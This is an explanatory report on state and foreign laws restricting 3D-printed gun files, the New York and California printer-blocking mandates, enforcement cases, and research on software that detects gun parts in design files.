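New Jersey and Delaware made it a crime to distribute gun files within the state. California chose civil liability instead. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023), in force since January 2024, allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes a gun file to a person in California. It exempts files sent to federally licensed manufacturers, service members on duty, police agencies and forensic laboratories. The state, a county or a city can seek up to $25,000 per violation and a court order to stop the distribution. The distributor is also strictly liable for injuries caused by a gun made from the file, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

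Even under strict liability, a victim would have to show which file the gun came from and who supplied it. The design may be easy to identify, as the designers' boasts about police photographs suggest. The supplier is harder to identify when identical copies exist in many places.

California's second law, Assembly Bill 1263, took effect on 1 January 2026 and targets people who run websites. The California Department of Justice's *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns, Firearm Manufacturing* (2025) describes the changes. The definition of gun code, previously limited to guns, frames and unfinished frames, now also covers barrels, silencers, large magazines, conversion devices and some accessories. People harmed by unlawful distribution can now sue, which previously only government lawyers could do. If a site offers gun files to unlicensed Californians and encourages visitors to share or use them,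 a court will presume that its owners and managers broke the law unless they prove otherwise.

The act also made it a misdemeanour to knowingly or wilfully promote or facilitate the unlawful manufacture of guns, whether or not design files are involved. A conviction generally brings a ten-year ban on having guns. A parallel civil rule covers reckless conduct too. Prosecutors could use these provisions against a written guide or a video, so they are broader than a rule on design files and more exposed to a free-speech challenge.

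Other states followed in 2026. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that Washington's new law covers digital files as well as making certain guns, and that New Jersey now prohibits unlicensed people from possessing instructions for printing guns. A Minnesota bill that would have banned distribution failed when legislators adjourned in May.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the penal law and the criminal procedure law* (2026), a bill introduced on 7 April, would make it a misdemeanour to intentionally distribute gun files to anyone in the state except a gunsmith with both state and federal licences. It would also add the offence to the list of crimes for which police can seek an eavesdropping warrant. That power is striking for a misdemeanour, but it fits the practical problem, since people can share files in private messages that no public search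 would find.

New Jersey's move from restricting distribution of the files to restricting possession addresses files that someone downloaded years ago or received from abroad, which the earlier laws did not cover. But possession is harder to detect. States Newsroom notes that people can email a blueprint, keep it on a flash drive or send it through an encrypted service long before they make anything. Police will usually discover the file only after they have another reason to search the device.

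### California tests its law

The defendants in California's February 2026 suit kept their files available in the state after both the first and second California laws took effect. On 17 June 2024, five months after the first law took effect, an analyst in the attorney general's office visited their pages from a California internet address and downloaded all of the more than 200 files available. The analyst returned in March 2025 for the new releases. On 7 January 2026, six days after the second law took effect, the analyst downloaded the whole collection again, which had grown to more than 240 files covering over 150 designs for guns and prohibited accessories.

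According to the California Attorney General, the pages had no check on a visitor's location and no request for a manufacturer's licence. State agents then used one package to print and assemble a functioning handgun within a working day. The complaint is one side's account, but CTRLPEW does not claim in its own suit to have screened out Californians and argues that it cannot do so.

Screening visitors by location is the mildest way to enforce a state's ban, because the publisher can still serve people elsewhere. Defense Distributed has done this since 2020. CTRLPEW objects that a publisher cannot reliably tell whether an anonymous visitor is in California, is a Floridian on holiday or belongs to an exempt group such as the police. It also says that the platforms it relies on do not necessarily let it check each user's legal status.

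Both positions are partly right. Screening keeps out people who make no effort to get past it, which is enough to support the argument about casual access. But it cannot control what approved visitors do with the files afterwards. Its effect also depends on how a site screens people. Everytown mentions sites that only ask members to declare that they live in the United States, and people have downloaded files from those sites thousands of times.

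California wants millions of dollars in penalties and a permanent order against distribution. By 1 May 2026 it had also asked the San Francisco court for a preliminary injunction. The state told the court that it might need internet providers and social-media platforms to carry out such an order. That would be more effective than fining people who live in Florida, but much less targeted, because if a provider took the pages down, Floridians and Texans would lose them too. In October, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (Sharp, 2026) described the suit as part of a coordinated campaign that had since reached a maker of printer filament.

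The suit seems to have already stopped CTRLPEW's designer from releasing new gun-related work. He says he has stopped, and he has a reason to emphasise this, because his own lawsuit depends on showing that California has injured him. Still, he has given up income and an audience, and he promises to resume at once if he wins. The first California law had been in force for two years while the collection grew, and the second took effect only five weeks before the suit. He blames the suit for his decision, and the prospect of a large bill probably did influence him more than the first law had. CTRLPEW also complains that California is demanding that it "claw back" material it released years ago, and that difficulty is why the state's remedy works better on future designs than on past ones.

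### Asking platforms to remove files

Prosecutors can also ask companies to act voluntarily. In March 2025, after police had seized Creality printers in several gun cases, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg wrote to the company. He asked it to remove gun blueprints from its cloud library and to build detection into its products. Creality both hosts designs and makes printers, so it could have restricted both the files and the machines. In July, after similar pressure from Bragg, the design library Thingiverse said it would screen uploads automatically. It had previously relied mainly on users to report gun files.

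Requests like these avoid most of the constitutional problems, since a private company can refuse to host a lawful file. They also affect the places where a casual user is most likely to look. Someone who has just bought a printer will probably start with the library that came with it. If that library has no gun parts, the person has to search elsewhere, and some people will not bother.

To remove gun parts, a company that hosts millions of models must first find them, and people can rename or disguise the files. Everytown says some mainstream social-media sites already forbid instructions for printing guns but enforce the rule weakly. Groups dedicated to printed guns run their own sites and have no reason to honour a request to remove files. Removing files from the big libraries therefore hinders casual users, which could be worthwhile, but determined users can still get everything they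 could before.

### Prosecutors usually charge the gun

American publishers who break the export rule on ready-to-print gun files can face up to 20 years in federal prison, but people still post such files openly.

When prosecutors do bring a case against someone involved in sharing printed-gun designs, the charges tend to concern physical items, such as guns or ammunition, rather than the files. In 2024 New York police recovered more than 100 printed guns from Peter Celentano, an administrator of one of the largest platforms for printed-gun designs, and he pleaded guilty to possessing machine guns. In 2023 federal agents in California arrested a man who had shared blueprints and offered to help others print guns, but the initial complaint charged him with drug and ammunition offences.

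A court in Illinois sentenced a man to eight years in September 2026 for printing unregistered guns. Parker (2026), in *Southern Illinois man who printed unregistered 3D guns sentenced to 8 years*, reports that police raided his home after customs officers in New York intercepted a parcel addressed to him, which prosecutors said contained two silencers. The investigation began with that parcel and did not depend on tracing a download.

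It makes sense that prosecutors prefer to charge people over guns rather than files, because a jury can look at a gun, the penalties are heavy, and the defendant has no free-speech argument. As a result, American criminal cases provide little evidence about whether punishing people for files deters anyone.

### Countries that punish possession of files

Several countries, none of them bound by the First Amendment, have stricter laws on these files than most American states do. Their laws differ mainly in whether a prosecutor must prove that the person meant to do something with the file.

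| Jurisdiction | What the law punishes | Is the file alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, Australia | Possessing a digital blueprint for making a gun on a printer or milling machine, with up to 14 years in prison (Firearms Act 1996, as amended in 2015) | Yes, unless an exemption or defence applies |
| Singapore | Possessing such a blueprint without authorisation (Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Act 2021) | Yes |
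| Canada | Possessing or accessing gun files in order to make or traffic guns, or distributing them knowing that someone intends this, with up to 10 years in prison (Criminal Code, as amended in 2023) | No, the prosecutor must prove the purpose or knowledge |
| United Kingdom | Making a gun without authority (Firearms Act 1968), and possessing information useful to a terrorist (Terrorism Act 2000) | Under the terrorism law, if the material qualifies and the person has no reasonable excuse |
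| Japan | Making or possessing a gun without permission, and since 2024 publicly inciting others to possess one illegally | No |

The New South Wales law has the widest reach of these. It covers a blueprint that a person controls on somebody else's computer, even one outside the state, so keeping the file in cloud storage is no defence. Canada's rule requires prosecutors to prove more, which gives researchers, journalists and curious people more protection. A person with a folder of gun files and no printer would be committing a serious crime in Sydney but might not be committing any crime in Toronto.

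A country does not need a law on files to punish someone for making printed guns. In 2014, when few people anywhere had tried to make one, a court in Yokohama, Japan, sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for doing so. Police had his guns, so they did not need to build a case around his designs.

Police in the strict countries still find printed guns. In 2024, police seized 21 from one home in Perth, Western Australia. The same year, Canadian police recovered 13 printers and several printed gun parts from Pascal Tribout's home in Quebec, and he later admitted to hate speech and a printed-gun scheme. In 2025, a British court convicted three men of planning a terrorist attack on an Islamic centre. Police had recovered a printed gun from one of them. Spanish police raided a workshop and found 19 printed handgun frames and more than 30 manuals on explosives and printed guns.

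These cases prove that file laws and strict gun laws do not stop everyone. They are poor evidence of how many people the laws deter, because someone who searches for the files without success and gives up never appears in a police report. Even if a possession offence deters nobody, it allows a charge when police raid a suspect and find the plans and the printer before a gun is finished. Allowing police to intervene that early may be the main benefit of the law in Australia and Singapore.

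### Have bans made files harder to find?

The best international count comes from a second study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, which Everytown also cites. They found 186 police encounters with printed guns between mid-2014 and August 2023, 110 of them in North America. There were 13 times as many incidents from 2020 to 2022 as in the three years before. The count relies on media and police reports, so part of the rise may come from officers and reporters learning what to look for.

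Neither the rise nor the lower number outside North America shows whether file bans work. During the rise, printers improved, kits became harder to buy and designers released much better guns, and any of these changes could have hidden a modest effect from a ban. Many countries outside North America also restrict barrels, ammunition and ownership itself, and a file law is a small part of that difference.

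California's downloads are more direct evidence, but they show only that one large publisher remained accessible to Californians for two years after the state made distribution unlawful. The analyst already knew which pages to visit. A 15-year-old with a new printer and a vague idea might not, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a person could find the files.

Everytown supports file bans but expects little from them on their own. It says they make blueprints harder to find, but that "dedicated lawbreakers" will still find copies. It offers no measurement for the first claim. Its stake in the California printer bill gives it a reason to describe file laws as inadequate, but the record supports its claim that copies remain available.

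Some teenagers in Everytown's report supplied printed guns to others, which complicates the case for limiting casual access. Police in the Seattle area found that a 13-year-old had got a gun from a 14-year-old who was making them. A 14-year-old in Detroit and a 16-year-old in Utica, New York, were running printed-gun businesses from home. A file ban might have discouraged the 13-year-old from printing a gun, but he could get one from someone else. If each persistent maker supplies several less persistent customers, hiding the files from casual users will prevent fewer guns than the number of discouraged users suggests.

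Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could ask people with no background in guns to try to find a named type of design, under supervision and without printing it, and record how many find one and how long they take. They could run this test before and after a state's ban, both there and in a similar state without a ban, to see whether the law changed anything. The large libraries could publish how many gun files they remove and how soon the same files reappear. Police could record where arrested makers got their designs, which they can often learn from a seized computer.

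Seized guns could also show whether lawsuits like California's slow the flow of new designs, because each published design has a release date. If legal pressure on publishers is working, the printed guns that police recover in 2027 and 2028 should increasingly come from old releases. Guns made from designs only a few months old would mean that other publishers had taken over. The test would become less useful as AI tools let people generate designs without a publisher. It also requires police to identify the design of every printed gun they recover, which few forces do routinely.

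## What the New York and California printer laws require

Governments cannot recall gun files, so New York and California have turned to regulating the printers that use them. New York's governor signed the country's first law on gun-blocking printers on 27 May 2026, and California's governor signed the second on 26 September. Neither law requires any printer on sale today to check a file. Before such a requirement can apply, in New York a group of experts must find the technology feasible, and in California a private standards organisation must publish a standard showing that it is feasible.

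### Which machines and parts New York covers

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the New York measures in January to close what she called the "plastic pipeline", and signed them as part of the state budget. According to 3DPrint.com's *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026), the package also makes it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute files for illegal guns and gun parts. Police agencies must report to the state the printed guns they recover, and these reports could eventually supply some of the evidence this debate lacks.

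The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), section 837-aa of the Executive Law, defines a "three-dimensional printer" as any machine that can use a digital design file to build an object by adding material or reshape one by removing material. The second part covers computer-controlled milling machines and, on its face, lathes, routers and probably laser cutters. The definition has no minimum size or price and no exception for industrial equipment, so a cheap home printer and a factory's metal printer come under the same rule.

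Including milling machines closes a gap, because a mill can cut metal. One mill marketed for gun-making costs $3,250, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). California's new law covers only machines that build objects in layers.

New York's definitions of blocking technology and detection algorithm nearly match those in the California bill. The technology has to catch files for complete guns, unfinished frames and receivers, any "major component" of a gun, and machine gun conversion devices. It must be "capable of ensuring" that no uncleared job starts, which is a very high standard if read literally. The June version of California's bill included an instruction that its regulator not demand a perfect success rate, but New York's law does not. The people who write the rules will have to decide how many gun parts a compliant printer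 may miss.

### How New York reaches a sales ban

New York has 90 days from the law's effective date to convene a working group. Its members must include experts in 3D printing, AI and digital security, gun regulation, public safety and consumer product safety. The group then has up to a year to recommend minimum standards for the technology and safeguards against circumvention. The Division of Criminal Justice Services, a state agency, has nine months to turn the recommendations into rules. The sales ban takes effect one year after the division issues the rules.

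Those periods add up to three years, but news reports disagree about when they began. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reported on 10 June that the law would take effect the following week, while 3DPrint.com expected that later in the summer. Either way, the ban would start in the second half of 2029 or a little before. The division could move faster, because only the final year is a fixed wait. Delay seems more likely, since nobody has written rules like these before.

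The state had until mid-September to convene the group if ABC7's date is right, or until sometime in the autumn if 3DPrint.com's is. It does not seem to have announced a first meeting by early December, although the group could have met without publicity.

The group can also stop the process by reporting that requiring blocking technology is not technologically feasible. The division then does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind. The law sets no date for the group to reconsider, and it does not define "feasible". Software that recognises exact copies of known gun files would be much easier to build than software that recognises new designs, so the group's decision may depend on which it thinks the law requires.

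The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the law, argues that independent experts on the panel can at best "pause the clock" until a vendor offers a new product. It also warns that established manufacturers could fill the seats and favour standards that shut out competitors. The law does not prevent this, because it lists the fields of expertise the panel needs but does not limit members' financial interests.

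The law also authorises the division to keep a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer manufacturers, software vendors and other experts could use it to develop and test detection algorithms. The division must guard against unauthorised access and forbid users to publish the contents. A leak of designs that already circulate widely would do little additional harm, but leaked scans of unusual seized guns could do more, because some of those designs may never have been public.

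### What sellers would face

Section 396-eeee of the General Business Law, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bars any person or company from selling or delivering a printer in New York unless it has blocking technology. The wording covers an individual selling a used printer as well as a shop selling new ones. It does not affect people who keep the printers they have, and neither section makes it an offence for an owner to disable the check.

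The penalty is $5,000 for each product, about 18 times the price of a cheap home printer, but it applies only to a "gun industry member", a term defined elsewhere in the General Business Law. A company that sells printers to schools and hobbyists could argue that it is not in the gun industry. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop any seller's unlawful sales and order restitution, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. For a large manufacturer, an order to stop selling in New York would probably matter more than the penalty.

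Only a buyer who holds both a New York gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get an unblocked machine. The buyer must also write to the attorney general, who checks the licences and authorises the sale in writing. The section does not exempt other buyers, such as hospitals and aerospace companies.

### The California bill before August

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's bill, AB 2047, in February 2026. Under the original bill, the state's Department of Justice would have investigated and certified detection algorithms, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Legislators soon amended the bill so that manufacturers would instead attest that their own printers complied. The Assembly passed the bill 58 to 19.

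The 15 June version set firm dates. The department would publish performance standards by September 2028, manufacturers would submit attestations by March 2029, and the department would publish a list of compliant printers by June 2029. From December 2029, nobody could sell a printer that lacked blocking technology or was not on the list. Violations could cost up to $25,000 each, although a retailer that had checked the list would have a defence.

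According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the department's standards would also have had to set acceptable rates for false positives and for missed gun parts, and algorithms would have needed regular updates as new designs appeared. The bill also made it a misdemeanour to disable or circumvent the technology with intent to make guns, or to sell a modified printer to help someone make them illegally. It exempted printers made exclusively for licensed gun manufacturers, law enforcement, film props and companies in several industries, including aerospace and biomedicine.

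Legislators removed almost all of this over the summer. Digests of the successive versions on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site indicate that they removed the crime from the bill on 2 July. On 17 August they removed the printer list, the civil penalties and the sales ban, and made the state wait for a standard from ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials. On 28 August they put the sales ban back. On 31 August the Senate approved the bill 30–10 and the Assembly approved it 60–18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

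No legislator seems to have explained the changes publicly, but the committee analyses suggest some reasons. Staff of the Senate's Public Safety Committee asked what "circumvent" meant, and noted that part of the proposed crime seemed to cover any modified printer, even one whose blocking technology still worked. They thought the requirement of criminal intent would protect most hobbyists. The EFF disagreed and argued that the provision would in effect criminalise third-party open-source software, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The committee approved the bill with amendments on 30 June, and two days later the bill no longer included the crime.

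The same staff could not find any performance standard for gun-detection software. They doubted that the department had the technical capacity to write one, or even to judge whether ASTM's standard met the bill's requirements. The August changes relieved the department of most of that work. Those changes came from the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost, so money may also have been a reason for them.

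Fabbaloo, a 3D-printing news site, speculates more cynically in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) that senators knew the technology would not work but did not want to vote against a gun bill, so they arranged for ASTM to take the blame. This is possible, but it does not easily explain why legislators restored the sales ban eleven days after removing it.

### California's trigger

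Under the enrolled text of AB 2047, the Department of Justice must check by 1 July 2027, and every quarter after that, whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology in printers. The standard must also demonstrate that equipping printers with the technology is feasible. Standards usually specify how a product should perform or how to test it, so the department may have to judge feasibility from a document written for a different purpose.

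If the department finds that a standard qualifies, it has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations. One year after that, selling a printer without compliant technology becomes unlawful. The department can adopt parts of ASTM's standard, change them or add its own requirements. It can also borrow from another state, so New York's rules could influence California's, but they cannot start the process.

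| Step | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on feasibility | A working group convenes within 90 days and reports within a year | The Department of Justice looks for an ASTM standard every quarter, starting by July 2027 |
| Rules | Within nine months of the recommendations | Within 24 months of finding a qualifying standard |
| Sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
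| Start of the ban if officials use all their time | Around mid-2029 | Mid-2030 if the department finds a standard in July 2027, or mid-2032 if it finds one in June 2029 |
| If the technology is not ready | No rules until the group finds it feasible | No rules, and the duty to check ends if ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029 |

The July 2029 cut-off does not clearly end the process. If ASTM has published nothing by then, the department "shall not be required" to make further determinations, but the act does not forbid it from making one. If ASTM published a standard in 2031, a willing attorney general could argue that the process can still begin, though a manufacturer would surely argue that it cannot.

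The final act covers more machines than the June bill did. It drops the exemptions for industrial buyers, licensed gun manufacturers, and private resale of older printers. It exempts only printers used exclusively to make props in the entertainment industry, although the department may add other exceptions by regulation. Once the ban begins, a Californian could give away an old printer but could not lawfully sell it without compliant technology.

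The act makes selling one unlawful but sets no penalty and creates no right to sue. State lawyers could probably use California's general law against unlawful business practices, which would be a weaker deterrent than a penalty of $25,000 per violation.

Companies that develop detection software need gun files to test it, but sharing those files in California could expose them to a lawsuit under the state's 2023 law on gun files. AB 2047 solves this problem by exempting people who distribute files solely to develop or test blocking technology, or to keep a library for that purpose.

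### Whether ASTM will write a standard

ASTM is a private organisation that writes technical standards by consensus, and California cannot order it to write this one. ASTM International's *F42 Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) lists eight subcommittees under its committee on 3D printing, covering subjects such as test methods, design, materials and data, but none dealing with guns. The fact sheet predates the California law, so ASTM may have started work since then, but it does not seem to have announced a project on gun blocking.

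The Public Safety Committee's staff received information in June indicating that ASTM would publish "the relevant standards" a few months before September 2028. The staff did not say in their analysis who supplied this information or whether a drafting group existed. If the date is right, California's ban could begin in about 2031. But Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, considered a standard very unlikely and doubted that ASTM was interested.

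ASTM's consensus rules make the outcome hard to predict. Manufacturers that oppose blocking could use the process to delay a standard, while companies that sell detection software have a financial reason to propose one. A firm that already controls its printers' software might also welcome a standard that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. California has in effect let the industry help decide whether it will be regulated. The state could instead have let its own Department of Justice decide when the technology was ready, but Senate staff doubted that the department had the technical capacity to do so.

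### Washington and Colorado

Washington State considered a sales ban before New York did. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* describes the proposal, which barred the sale of any printer without software to inspect print files. Tom's Hardware also lists Colorado among the states with bills similar to California's.

Neither state seems to have enacted a printer mandate. Both legislatures had finished their regular sessions by mid-June. At that point the Associated Press still described New York's law as the first of its kind and named only California as considering a similar one. Washington's legislators agreed in 2026 to restrict gun files and making guns at home, but apparently not to require changes to the printers.

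### The case for blocking printers

Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, argues that existing laws punish people only after they have made a gun, while blocking the printer would stop them from making one. The California Police Chiefs Association agrees and adds that the bill does not restrict lawful printing. Supporters worry especially about teenagers and people barred from owning guns, who cannot pass a background check for a factory-made one. Everytown gave the Judiciary Committee the example of a Santa Clara County man on probation for domestic violence. Officers found a printer running in his closet, along with two loaded guns, three nearly finished ones and 35 machine gun conversion devices.

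Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg told ABC7 that printers unable to make guns could be "a complete game changer". In July 2026, without waiting for the laws to take effect, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge asking them to adopt blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). Voluntary adoption could put the technology in new printers years before either state's ban. It would also give the New York working group and ASTM products to evaluate.

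The statistics behind the case are weaker than the individual stories. Bauer-Kahan cited an Everytown finding that police recoveries of printed guns rose 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024, but an increase that large can start from a very small number. California's figures show that recoveries of all ghost guns rose from three in 2013 to nearly 11,000 in 2021, then fell 23 percent by 2023. The totals in the Public Safety Committee's analysis do not separate printed guns from guns made from kits, so printing could have grown while kits declined.

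One of Bauer-Kahan's main examples also supports the bill less strongly than it first appears to. Police in Santa Rosa seized three printers and 167 guns in a single case, but 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. Those guns must once have had serial numbers, so most of them presumably came from factories. Blocking technology on printers would not have stopped that part of the operation.

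### Who objects, and why

Groups that rarely agree opposed AB 2047, including the National Rifle Association, the California Rifle and Pistol Association, the American Civil Liberties Union's California arm, the Free Software Foundation, the repair company iFixit, printer retailers and several aerospace firms. None of the four companies that dominate home-printer sales appears on the Public Safety Committee's list of opponents. Fabbaloo reports that large industrial manufacturers such as Stratasys also stayed silent, presumably because earlier versions of the bill exempted most of their customers.

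The gun groups argue that criminals will alter files or buy printers elsewhere while lawful users pay more for their machines. David Tobin, who runs the Community Manufacturing Initiative and led much of the campaign against the bill, told 3DPrint.com that the state should enforce its existing bans on making guns. That argument is incomplete, because police usually cannot enforce a ban on home manufacture until they have a reason to search the home. A check inside the printer, if it worked, would not require a search.

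Bill Decker's Association of 3D Printing supports both states' proposals, but he doubts they would work. He called them "more of a political statement than anything else", as Lieb (2026) reported in *‘It’s not going to work’*. Everytown insists that the technology already exists. Neither claim establishes how well software can recognise a gun part or how easily an owner could get around the check. Both legislatures left these technical questions to others.

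The privacy objection applies even if detection works perfectly. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that home printers lack the computing power to compare each job with an up-to-date list of banned files. Manufacturers would therefore have to use cloud-connected software to inspect jobs, including designs for medical devices or protest equipment. The coalition warned that a government could then expand the system to block other objects. Neither law requires cloud scanning, forbids it, or limits what a manufacturer may keep. New York's working group could address much of this by recommending that checks run on the owner's computer where possible and that manufacturers delete any files they receive.

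### Constitutional objections

In its analysis of the June bill, the Judiciary Committee saw little Second Amendment risk. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a gun for self-defence, but said its decision did not cast doubt on conditions for the commercial sale of arms. AB 2047 regulates commercial sales, and the products are printers, not guns. The committee also cited a 2018 federal appeals ruling that upheld registration and tax requirements for gun dealers and manufacturers.

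The California Rifle and Pistol Association relies instead on *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). Under that decision, if the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The National Rifle Association told Lieb that making guns at home is a tradition dating to the country's founding. If a court agreed that the right to have a gun includes a right to make one, the state would need to find a historical counterpart to a tool that blocks gun-making, and it is hard to think of one.

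However, challengers would face another obstacle because California already forbids anyone without a state manufacturing licence to print a gun. While that ban stands, blocking gun designs on a printer mostly prevents jobs that its owner could not lawfully carry out anyway. The best challenger may be a licensed manufacturer, because California allows it to print guns. The June bill exempted printers made for licensed manufacturers, but the final act does not, so they could be unable to buy a printer for lawful work unless the Department of Justice creates an exception. New York reduced this risk by exempting licensed gunsmiths.

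A law that makes printer manufacturers install blocking software could compel speech under the First Amendment if the software counts as speech. The Judiciary Committee thought the algorithms were arguably functional rather than expressive, since they only direct a printer to accept or refuse a job, but it considered the law unsettled. The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files would help a state defend such a law, because a manufacturer would have to show that its blocking software expressed something.

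A printer's owner would have a different complaint if the software wrongly refused a lawful design. Rory Mir of the EFF told Lieb that such systems end up blocking "a lot of lawful speech". The owner could still publish or share the file, so the refusal would burden speech less than New Jersey's law does. But for a sculptor or a costume maker, the finished object may be the expression. California's exemption for props would protect a film studio that uses its printers only for props, but not someone who prints a costume replica at home.

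Courts may not reach these questions for years. Until one of the states issues rules, manufacturers don't know what their software would have to do, and sellers can't violate either ban.

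## Recognising a gun part from a digital file

Software can already recognise a known gun design, even after someone has altered the file. Researchers have not shown that it can recognise a new design, or that it mistakes lawful objects for gun parts rarely enough to run in millions of homes. New York's working group will have to consider both problems, and so will ASTM if it writes a standard.

Neither state's law requires a particular method of detecting gun parts. Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues (2026) noted in *SAMS*, a paper on the security of 3D-printing files, that a detector under California's AB 2047 could compare file fingerprints, use computer vision or run another kind of AI model.

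Most methods start from the design file. An STL file describes an object's surface as a list of triangles, giving the positions of each triangle's corners and the direction that faces outwards. Roscoe and colleagues collected 2,779 STL files from Thingiverse, which averaged about 77,600 triangles each. A detector has to identify the object from these triangles.

### Matching exact copies

The simplest detector checks a file's bytes without analysing the shape they describe. A mathematical function called a hash turns the bytes into a short fingerprint, which the detector looks for in a list made from known gun files. If the fingerprint is on the list, the printer refuses the job. The check takes about a millisecond per file, according to Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a comparison of four detection methods. False alarms are almost impossible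 because different files practically never have the same fingerprint.

Exact matching fails if any byte of the file changes, because the fingerprint changes too, even if the shape stays the same. It is also close to useless on G-code, since two people who slice the same design with different settings get different instructions. Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, calls exact matching "incredibly fragile". He says the same about comparing shapes, but the evidence supports him less on that point.

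### Comparing shapes with a library

To compare shapes, software first has to describe each one in a way that does not depend on how the object is turned. Pham, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing*, used a description called the D2 shape distribution. Their program works in four steps:

1. It picks about a million pairs of random points on the object's surface.
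2. It measures the straight-line distance between the two points in each pair.
3. It divides the range from the shortest distance to the longest into 1,024 equal bins.
4. It calculates the share of the distances that falls into each bin.

For each bin, the program records the fraction of pairs whose distance falls into it. The output is a list of 1,024 numbers, and objects with similar shapes have similar lists. Turning or moving the object leaves the distances unchanged. The program also scales the bins to fit each object, so a pistol-shaped keyring and a full-sized pistol give much the same list. A practical filter would need to check the dimensions separately.

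The Columbia benchmark uses a different description, called a geometric signature. The software calculates the overtones that the object's surface would have if it vibrated like a bell. These come from the equation Δf = −λf, where f is a pattern of vibration across the surface and Δ, the Laplace–Beltrami operator, compares the pattern's value at each point with its values nearby. Each value of λ that solves the equation corresponds to one overtone.

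The resulting list of overtones stays almost the same if someone rotates the object or rebuilds its surface from different triangles. The detector calculates a list for each connected piece of the model, compares it with the lists for known devices, and raises an alarm if it finds a close match.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples which features separate gun parts from other objects. Researchers at Columbia University tested two classifiers. One, a neural network called PointNet, takes a cloud of points sampled from the object's surface. The other renders pictures of the object from many angles, analyses them with the kind of neural network used to classify ordinary photographs, and combines the results into one decision.

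A classifier usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the printer refuses a job. A lower threshold catches more gun parts but also blocks more lawful objects.

Pham and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,024-number lists from 80 percent of their models and tested it on the rest. During training, the software adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. For the loss, they used mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Test accuracy was 30 percent with 100 models and 99.72 percent with 4,000. The 98.03 percent they give as their main result averages training and test accuracy, which is an odd way to report it.

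A bigger problem is that the accuracy figure seems to measure how well the network tells guns from knives, since the two classes in the results are firearms and knives. The researchers showed that the distance graphs of some harmless objects looked different from those of weapons, but gave no false positive rate for such objects. They also left gun components to future work, although the most common printed gun in the United States needs only a printed frame.

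### Working back from G-code

Reconstructing a shape from G-code is hard partly because the files can be very long. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) describes a simple rectangular part with a few holes that required 173,490 lines.

*C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes software that reads only the coordinates in one type of movement command, which trace the object's outline. The software plots these points in three dimensions and flattens them into images from three directions. A neural network then sorts the images into ten classes, including pistols, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses.

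The researchers trained the network with cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ [y′ᵢ log(yᵢ) + (1 − y′ᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)]

For each class i, y′ᵢ is 1 if the object belongs to that class and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is the probability the network assigns to that class. A wrong answer given with high probability adds far more to the loss than one given with low probability.

The network classified 92.1 percent of test images correctly from one view and 93.6 percent from all three. But the 62,200 images came from only 22 models, each shown at many angles, and the researchers divided the images at random between training and testing. The test images were therefore new pictures of objects in the training set, and classifying them is much easier than recognising a gun part that was not in it.

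Li and colleagues also simulated a printer that uses cameras to monitor the object during printing. The best version was right 78.4 percent of the time. It decided after an average of about 71 images, out of an average of about 100, so much of the object would already exist when the printer stopped.

Many of the same researchers published a second dataset that year. Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, reported 98.16 percent accuracy on smaller images of 30 models, after picking out the recognisable images by hand and discarding the rest. A detector in a home printer has to judge every job, including objects with no recognisable shape.

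### The Columbia benchmark

Columbia University's test is the most relevant to the new laws because it includes altered files and measures false alarms. Its creators started with 28 designs for machine gun conversion devices and altered them in several ways that kept the devices printable, producing about 9,200 device shapes. They also gathered about 4,400 ordinary shapes from scanned household objects and mechanical parts. They kept roughly 4,000 device shapes and 1,000 ordinary ones out of training for the final test.

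The geometric signature missed two of the 4,000 device shapes and raised no false alarms on the 1,000 ordinary ones. It took about a tenth of a second per file. The two neural networks did nearly as well on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen device gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary object. The image network scored 0.9989, PointNet 0.9938 and file hashing 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

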